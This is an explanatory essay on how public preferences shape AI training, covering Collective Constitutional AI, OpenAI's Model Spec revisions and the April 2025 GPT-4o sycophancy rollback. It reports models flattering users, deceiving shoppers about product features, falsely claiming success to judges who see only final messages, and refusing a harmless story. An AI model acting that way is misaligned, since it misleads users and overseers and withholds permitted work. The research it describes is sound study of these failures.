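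In the food project, the researchers hid the addresses and types of the recipient organisations, because these might hint at clients' race, sex or age and invite prejudiced answers. This was a reasonable way to protect each comparison, but it meant participants couldn't have noticed if their choices, taken together, disadvantaged one of those groups. To find out, someone would have to check the totals afterwards.

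A comparison also leaves out how people will respond to a policy, which determined how well several sharing rules did in the investment game. Volunteers at 412 Food Rescue pick their own deliveries in an app. If an algorithm regularly offered them long drives, some might stop signing up, leaving food undelivered. Replaying past donations can't show whether volunteers would leave. Lee and colleagues planned a field trial to find out how people would behave, but as of 2019 they had not yet run one.

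### Candidate answers that are too alike

Comparisons can miss even a preference about single answers if annotators never see answers that differ in the relevant way. The food project's website drew recipients at random, so participants saw near and far organisations, in rich and poor areas. In RLHF, the candidate answers usually come from a language model and may all be similar.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with the answers of 21 language models. Each person chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent different values, for example a religious response, a secular one and a balance of the two. They focused on two contrasts that explain much of the variation in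 values surveys around the world. One is between traditional and secular-rational values, and the other is between survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, and self-expression values.

People in every country differed widely, but the models' answers in English were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, in a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. When the researchers asked a model for four answers to a request, the four included no traditional answer, or no survival answer, in 60 to 80 per cent of cases. (The averages they give elsewhere imply 85 per cent for traditional answers and 70 per cent for survival.) Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement and would like a reply that refers to her faith may therefore have to choose between four secular replies, and her choice will be recorded as a preference for one kind of secular reply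 over another.

Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help, because different words often expressed the same values. Asking one model to write all four answers together and to make them "represent diverse values" did help. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent on average, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

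Zhang and colleagues tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They took requests from PRISM, an existing human preference dataset, and trained models to favour each of the four values in turn. Models trained on ordinary candidate answers, even answers from 21 different models, expressed the desired value hardly more often than the originals did. Models trained on the varied candidates won around 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons with the originals. A language model rather than people picked the preferred answers and judged the results. It matched the researchers' labels only 78 to 86 per cent of the time, but since it judged every condition, its mistakes don't explain the difference.

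The researchers used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 requests, so the dataset shows where people disagree, which InstructGPT's data mostly did not. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, more than participants in the food project made in their first session, so developers could try fitting a separate model to each person.

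Better candidate answers make single comparisons more informative, but those comparisons still aren't judgements of a whole policy. For example, an annotator may choose a religious reply to a question about bereavement and still want a chatbot to treat believers and non-believers alike.

### Judging a whole from a sample or a summary

Defenders of pairwise comparison can reply that nobody judges a whole policy either. The participants in the food project saw graphs, 50 test cases and some recommendations. A graph with a line for each factor completely describes one person's model, but the policy they were helping to build combined 23 such models in a weighted vote, and averages for each group give only a rough idea of what it will do. A chatbot's policy is far more complicated, and no graph of it exists.

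A small sample easily misses rare failures. If a policy goes badly wrong in one case out of 100, someone who looks at 50 random cases has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the failures. A developer who collects 10,000 comparisons can expect about 100 to involve such a case. Many people judging many pairs will be better at finding faults in individual answers than a few people who each try to assess the whole policy.

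Summaries can reveal what neither method shows. The Gini index immediately showed that food was distributed unevenly, although it does not measure whether the food suited the people who received it. The writer of a summary chooses what to include, and voters may approve a policy because of what the summary omits. The unequal explanations in the shared-resource experiment raised a similar problem.

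A developer can also choose a sample that shows how the models differ. When participants in the food project decided between their two models, Lee and colleagues showed them every test case in which the models disagreed. If two chatbots give equivalent answers to 95 requests out of 100, a voter can learn most of how they differ by reading their answers to the other five. She would also need to know how rare such requests are, or she might overestimate how much the choice matters.

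## Public judgement of written rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Written rules are another way to let people judge a whole policy. A voter can read "do not endorse cruelty" in seconds, and the rule applies to thousands of conversations she will never see. In 2023, Anthropic asked members of the public to vote on rules like this one and trained a chatbot on the result. In 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge chatbot answers and used their judgements to revise its published rules.

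### Statements and votes from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles. To find out what the public would choose, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a website that invited people to help pick rules for a chatbot.

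For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution.

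Huang and colleagues report 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes and an average of 34 votes per person, but dividing the votes by the number of participants gives 38. The vote count probably includes votes from people the researchers later removed, since the two groups of voters in their published chart total 1,094 people.

To take part, people had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. In pilots without this requirement, participants had submitted off-topic or meaningless text. Because of the requirement, the votes represent Americans already interested in AI better than they represent Americans in general. The researchers expected little bias because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it, and the other 42 per cent had not heard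 of it.

### From votes to 75 principles

The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and nonsensical statements, which left 275, about a quarter of the total. Some removals depended on the moderators' view of what a constitution is for. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so.

The researchers then needed an aggregation rule. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

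score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept statements that scored at least 0.723. The two statements below are hypothetical, but the group sizes come from the published chart:

| | Agreement in group A (708 people) | Agreement in group B (386 people) | Agreement overall | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement 1 | 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

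Statement 1 has more supporters, but only statement 2 passes. Because the smaller group could block a statement that most people liked, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI training, is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. Members of a small religious community might vote like everyone else on most statements and so be split between the two groups. If they all objected to one statement, its score would hardly change.

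The researchers, not the participants, decided how much agreement a statement needed. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They matched the number because they didn't know whether the training would work with a much longer or shorter text. The resulting threshold was slightly above the median score of 0.70, so it excluded more than half of the statements.

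The excluded statements included one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both, so the constitution doesn't settle which should come first. Huang and colleagues see the generally low disagreement as a sign of common ground. It may also reflect the kind of statement people submitted, since few would vote against a statement that a chatbot should be honest, fair or kind.

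Next, the researchers merged similar statements by hand. For instance, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. This stopped an idea from gaining influence just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, expresses doubts about this step, because keeping the duplicates would in some ways have represented majority opinion better.

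Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turns a requirement into something to maximise, and someone can want a chatbot to be respectful without always wanting the most respectful answer.

The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, and the two shared roughly half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles about giving answers suitable for children or avoiding medical advice.

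### How the text became a training signal

Constitutional AI uses principles at two stages. First, the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. Later, another model, the grader, receives a prompt, two possible answers and a principle, and decides which answer fits the principle better.

Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour. One answer suggests a polite conversation and the other suggests letting down the neighbour's tyres. If the principle is to choose the response that is "as law abiding as possible", the grader should pick the conversation. Its choice becomes a pairwise comparison that helps train a reward model, as an annotator's choice would.

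The public voted on general rules, but Anthropic still trained the chatbot on judgements of single answers, which a model made by applying those rules. Anthropic also kept using human annotators' comparisons to teach helpfulness.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The first versions were annoying. When a user typed "hey", they might apologise for earlier harmful responses they had never given. Comparisons about harmlessness had outweighed those about helpfulness, so the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons less weight. They made this technical adjustment without asking the public, although it affected every conversation with the models.

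The researchers also used the same prompts for both models. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake, because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. A principle about helping people with disabilities, for example, would have little effect on training if none of the prompts involved disability.

### How the public's model differed

The two models performed about equally well on standard tests. The model trained on the public's constitution scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, while the model trained on Anthropic's scored 72.4 and 85.2 per cent. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful.

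The results for harmlessness are unclear. Huang and colleagues report a score 22 points higher for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. But they label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, and interpret it as a difference in helpfulness. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference, and any difference was small.

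The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers tested, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls this difference clear but small. The public's model also answered some questions the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it answered no and explained the evidence, while the other model replied that it had no view on such claims.

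On questions from political opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to stay out of politics, so a developer can't check whether a model follows the public's rules by checking whether it shares the public's views.

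### Judging answers to revise a rule

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions early pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August 2025. Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

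OpenAI asked participants to compare answers to prompts, not to read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. Each prompt came with four answers, three of them written to reflect different opinions about how best to reply. Participants ranked the answers, gave reasons, scored criteria for judging them, and wrote criteria of their own.

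To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. When this ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

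It is hard to say how much of this agreement is due to the rules. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. It might have agreed with people nearly as often without reading the rules. OpenAI could have measured the text's contribution by also testing the ranker without the Model Spec. The average also depends on which prompts OpenAI chose, and less divisive ones would have raised it.

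OpenAI then tried two ways to find rule changes that would reduce the disagreements. In the first, which was automated, a model studied the cases where people and the ranker disagreed, proposed new wording, and kept proposals that brought the ranker closer to people's rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher couldn't read responses from a million people.

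Both methods used the rankings to produce a proposed sentence that OpenAI's staff could read, argue about and reject, rather than to train a reward model. OpenAI's researchers had no such chance to reject InstructGPT's hedging in advance. If a model had proposed "hedge even when the answer is obvious" as a written rule, somebody would probably have objected. However, a revised sentence changes nothing for users until OpenAI trains a model to follow it.

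OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, reports that OpenAI adopted a change allowing political content aimed at a broad audience. LLMBase, another secondary account, reports that participants also supported political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused this because it could allow individual targeting on a large scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that change pending more research and product work.

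A good argument for the refusal is that a participant who ranks four versions of one political message can't see what would happen if a campaign generated ten million messages, each for a different voter. OpenAI says its study didn't ask people to consider such effects. But participants who disagreed with the decision couldn't overrule it, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

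### Inferring principles from pairwise choices

Researchers can also try to recover principles from ordinary preference data. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method called Inverse Constitutional AI, which starts with pairs of answers and people's choices between them. A language model suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "prefer the more detailed answer". Software groups similar suggestions so that each idea appears only once. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the original pairs, and the principles that best predict people's choices form the constitution.

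In their own version, Bell and colleagues calculate a principle's score like this:

score = correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

Adding 9 to the number of relevant pairs before dividing keeps a principle that rarely applies from getting a high score by luck. A principle that is relevant to 200 pairs and predicts 150 correctly scores 0.72, while one that is relevant to only four pairs and predicts all of them correctly scores 0.31.

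A principle can predict choices well without being the reason for them. In one example from their data, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one because, she wrote, the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive in asking the user to rephrase the question in English. A model might instead infer from her choice that she likes detail. Training on "prefer detail" would reproduce this choice but could lead to worse answers elsewhere.

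Bell and colleagues therefore gave the language model the annotators' written reasons as well as their choices. This reduces the guesswork, but the researchers acknowledge that different constitutions can still explain the same data equally well.

Choices between answers also reveal little about a value, such as safety, if all the answers already respect it. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons annotators gave for their choices in one dataset with what people in another wrote when asked which principles an AI should follow. Fairness appeared in 0.7 per cent of responses in the first dataset and 11.5 per cent in the second, and safety appeared in 2.5 and 10.7 per cent respectively. For this reason, half of the principles in the new constitution came from general statements of values and half from the reasons for choices.

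### Whole constitutions and single principles

Bell and colleagues then showed 51 people their constitution and one produced by Inverse Constitutional AI, each with ten principles. For their own use, 41 people preferred the Bell constitution and ten preferred the other. When asked which should govern AI for the American population, 40 chose the Bell constitution, ten chose the other and one had no preference.

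Another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each constitution, without seeing the full lists. This time the new constitution's principles received slightly lower average ratings on all nine measures, including personal agreement, clarity and fairness, although most of the differences could easily be due to chance.

Like the users in the Ostrogorski paradox, these participants favoured different things depending on whether they judged parts or wholes, but probably for a different reason. Although a principle about clear writing is good on its own, a constitution with ten principles about style and directness has an obvious gap, which people notice only when they see the whole list. Participants' comments support this explanation. All 70 that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and one participant said the other constitution focused more on style.

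Anthropic had people vote on one statement at a time. Even if every principle in a constitution has wide support, voters may think the complete text leaves out something important. The researchers could have checked for this by asking voters to compare complete drafts.

The result doesn't show how much the annotators' reasons helped, because the new constitution also drew on the general statements of values, which the other did not use. Those statements may account for most of its popularity. The sample was also small.

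### AI representatives in a discussion

Voting on statements leaves little room for people to hear one another's arguments. In Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, researchers from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could argue on people's behalf. They recruited 746 Americans, and each took part in three procedures in random order:

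| Procedure | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct discussion | Took part in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| AI representative | Gave an interview to an agent, which then spoke for her in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| One AI alone | Gave an interview to a single AI, which decided without any discussion | 6.1 |

Each procedure divided a budget among four priorities, such as four ways to protect privacy. The participants were judging how a group had reached its decision, and that decision was much simpler than a constitution.

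Anthis and colleagues emphasise that AI representatives closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between one AI alone and direct discussion, a figure that comes from one questionnaire. Representatives closed 58 per cent of the gap when participants compared the three procedures directly, and 40 per cent in ratings given during the procedures. They did better on fairness, where their ratings did not differ significantly from those for direct discussion.

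In the direct discussions, one person talked with four AIs, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI representatives can replace discussion between people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare AI representatives with a discussion among humans, which they had not experienced. Most thought their representative had described their views accurately, though one felt the representative had been "steamrolled".

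Some agents had more influence than others in these discussions. In 5,947 discussions where agents represented simulated people, the researchers measured how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted. The match score is 100 minus half the total difference between the two budgets in percentage points. If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent among four priorities and the group gives each 25 per cent, the differences add up to 40 points and the score is 80. Agents achieved closer matches when they were instructed to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 also achieved closer matches than those that ran on four other models.

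People who wrote more in the Polis vote did not get extra votes, but with AI representatives, people who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could gain more influence. Eighty per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

### What agreement with a rule captures

Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents drafted written policies on governing groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers then switched to budgets so that more money for one priority would mean less for another. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but Anthropic's voters didn't have to make trade-offs either. They could support creativity, caution and helpfulness without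 saying which should take priority.

Some principles in the resulting constitution conflict. One favours the response most likely to go along with the user's questions "without filter", while another forbids advice on committing unlawful acts. A third favours the "least scary" response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's wrote one. Huang and colleagues cite this as a sign that the public's model reflected its constitution. But people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats or of machines taking control. A principle about being as helpful as possible would also have supported writing the story.

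In another of their examples, a user asked whether the model could learn new things, and the public's model replied that it was continuously learning and becoming smarter. The researchers connect this with a principle that favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement". The answer was misleading, even though truthfulness appears repeatedly in the same constitution. Training applied each principle separately, so the constitution gave no guidance about which mattered more. Huang and colleagues accept that such trade-offs need much more human input.

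The Model Spec deals with some conflicts by giving its rules different levels of authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change many default behaviours but not the hard limits. For example, if a user asks to be insulted for fun, the model should usually comply despite a default against abuse, but it should refuse to help anyone make a bomb.

Ranking the rules still leaves room for interpretation. Under one statement in the Model Spec, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI admits that different readings of this statement could lead to different rankings of the same answers. To limit this discretion, OpenAI adds examples. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. Two people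 could both support a rule against judging users but disagree about this case. Support for abstract principles can also be unstable, so a single vote may not show what people would want after seeing a few examples.

A trained model may then fail to follow even a clear rule. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well their models followed the constitutions. They relied on a few revealing prompts and on asking a model whether it agreed with a principle, which is a poor test of whether the model acts on that principle. According to *C3AI* (2025), researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow particular principles.

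Bell and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of text matters. They trained one small model on each of their two constitutions and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They judged that the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for the other. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias. Huang and colleagues relied heavily on such tests, so they may have missed important differences between Anthropic's two models.

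OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its models did not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI has published a set of tests for each part of the Model Spec, which lets it look for such failures.

### Public rules and private decisions

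The main advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can argue about it. Someone who disliked InstructGPT's hedging had no such rule to dispute. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts constitutions with crowdworkers' choices, which the public can't easily examine. OpenAI similarly says that publishing the Model Spec helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or intentional. For example, if a chatbot lectures a user about tobacco, a critic can cite the rule against lecturing and call the response a mistake. A critic who wants the chatbot to discourage smoking can ask OpenAI to change the rule.

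Written rules give critics something to contest even if the company writes every rule itself, without a public vote. The public gains little control by making suggestions if the company decides which ones to use. OpenAI's staff approve the final wording of the Model Spec, and public proposals are less likely to succeed when they concern rules with the highest authority. In Anthropic's experiment, researchers chose the participants, the threshold and the wording, although they published the data and were unusually open in explaining these choices.

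Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some decisions for themselves. They may know about patterns of misuse that participants can't see, and a majority could vote for something that harms other people. But these are reasons to refuse a particular proposal, and outsiders can assess them only if the company publishes the proposal with its explanation. OpenAI released its survey data, so other researchers can check whether its proposals matched what people asked for.

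Bell and colleagues argue that a constitution inferred from people's statements should remain a draft until those people have discussed and ratified it. OpenAI likewise says it can only find out whether it has interpreted participants correctly by asking them about the proposed change and its effects on the model. A company could do this by showing people the old and new wording, with answers from models trained on each, and letting them vote on which wording to keep.

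## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval in the moment

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users. In April 2025 it nonetheless released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that praised almost any idea a user put forward (VentureBeat, 2025). People who tried the update before its release had liked it.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with its users, flatters them or validates their feelings when an independent opinion would serve them better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

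### A new reward from users' ratings

OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, as it had trained InstructGPT, but this time combined several reward signals. These measured whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it. The weight OpenAI gave to each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of users, some that gave it fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

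OpenAI called this an early assessment. Three days earlier, it had published a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That account also described users' ratings as a normal part of training, not new to this update. Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new reward, so it is unclear how much of the change the ratings caused.

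Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, a user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer to her own question, without seeing an alternative. If she asks about her business plan, she has more reason than a contractor to enjoy hearing that it is brilliant.

### Why the update passed its tests

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. None of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm.

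OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between answers and usage with other users'. The results suggested that the users who had the update liked it. This trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users' ratings favoured flattery during training, they would favour it in the trial too.

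The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

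The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

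### From a slight preference to constant flattery

Suppose a user plans to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer explains the risks, and a flattering one praises her courage. In this hypothetical example, the main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The developer combines the signals using a weight, w:

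total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

The last column of the table uses the formula for the best policy from the section on InstructGPT, with the same penalty strength of 0.02. It assumes the starting model gives each answer half the time.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Flattering answers under the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
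| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | under 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 95% |

Doubling the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 turns a model that flatters about a quarter of the time into one that nearly always does. Several small changes to training could together have the same effect, even if each did little harm alone.

This is a case of reward over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a policy's score after the score stops reflecting what the developer wants. A user's approval depends partly on how useful an answer is and partly on how pleasant it is to read. Early in training, the two may improve together, because a confused or rude answer is neither useful nor pleasant. Later, pleasing the user may become an easier way to raise the score than giving better advice.

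In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed this in a simulated shop. They trained a small language model, Llama-2-7B, to advise customers, using judgements made straight after each conversation. As training continued, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. By the end of training with PPO, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and real value averaged −0.71. The gap was smaller with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, but satisfaction was still 0.95 and real value −0.51.

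### Sycophancy before and after the update

The risk was known well before the update, and it isn't limited to thumbs-up buttons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Sharma and colleagues studied five AI assistants, looking for answers that matched users' views, gave way to their claims about facts or copied their mistakes. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour agreement even when it is no more truthful.

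Later studies found sycophancy in many models. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and the rate changed little whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions that counted 58.2 per cent of cases as sycophantic. In 14.7 per cent of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. The 14.7 per cent figure is the better measure of harm, because the 58.2 per cent includes cases where the model corrected a mistake.

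*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined personal advice, which often has no correct answer to check against. It tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases.

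The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model, even though it left them less willing to repair the relationship.

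The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery. The other model criticised participants, which might have made them more contrite and less satisfied than a neutral conversation would have. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral model because people often took neutral answers as approval.

Naveed and Fain's results suggest that extra flattery may not increase approval. They used instructions to create one objective and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and compared these with a baseline that had no special instructions. In a test where a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. They then assigned 200 people to each discuss political topics with one of the four versions. Participants rated the objective version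 lowest for respect and satisfaction, but rated the baseline about as highly as the sycophantic versions.

The researchers measured accuracy in a separate test, so these participants didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. The objective version may have seemed cold, and its tone could have reduced approval as much as its disagreement did. Even so, users' ratings didn't reflect the large difference in reliability between the baseline and the most sycophantic version. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions.

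### Judging advice after seeing what happens

Liang and colleagues proposed having people judge an answer only after seeing a simulation of what the user does next and how it turns out. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

In their simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't and has to ask. The researchers scored each outcome as follows:

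- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,480 and the customer pays $1,850, the score is 0.8.

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback could win approval by making false claims about products. In one example, it said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. With hindsight feedback, the judge compared the conversations only after learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. This simulated outcome depended on the product, not on the chatbot's description of it, so the chatbot could no longer gain by making false promises. Even an inaccurate simulation need not give the chatbot a reason to lie.

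People didn't provide the training feedback. A larger language model played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcomes. The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 human participants, half of whom used each version:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
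| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why OpenAI's user trial could mislead it. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the conversation, although one led them to much worse purchases. They could tell the difference once they knew the outcome.

The shop is an unusually favourable setting, however, because the researchers knew which televisions had 8K resolution and could tell participants immediately. There is no comparable fact to look up when a user asks whether she should have apologised to her sister. Training on hindsight feedback also reduced sycophancy in general only slightly. On a separate test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the original model scored 68.5 per cent, the version trained on immediate feedback 70 per cent and the hindsight version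 66.7 per cent.

### Judges who can't see what the model did

The people who rated GPT-4o could read the whole answer but couldn't see its consequences. Sometimes judges can't even see everything the model has done. Theoretical work by Lang and others (2024), cited by Liang and colleagues, found that RLHF could teach a model to deceive people who see only part of its behaviour.

Suppose an AI agent installs software on people's computers and fails one time in five. Its users see only its final message. They approve of its work 80 per cent of the time if it reports failures honestly, but every time, at least at first, if it always claims success. A reward model trained on their judgements learns to score a claim of success above an admission of failure, even though the admission is more useful to someone whose installation has failed.

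Hindsight helps if the hidden failure comes to light, for instance when the user tries to open the program, but not if the agent has left her computer open to attackers and nobody notices. In that case, the judge needs to see more of what the agent did, such as the commands it ran and the errors it received.

Voters on whole policies can have the same problem. For example, people who use a chatbot for a month see only their own conversations.

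### Whether longer experience would have helped

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It could have asked people to use the old and new versions for two weeks each and then vote, as the players in the investment game voted after ten rounds under each rule.

There is a good case for this, because a single compliment can seem sincere, but a user who hears that all of her ideas are brilliant may realise that the praise means nothing. She may also have acted on some of the advice and seen the results. OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of wider use, but this may have been because far more people were using the update, rather than because each person had used it for longer.

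*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against relying on longer experience. Its main study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, often involving something unwise they had done or were considering. The study could compare the sycophantic AI with the neutral one, which Cheng and colleagues could not do.

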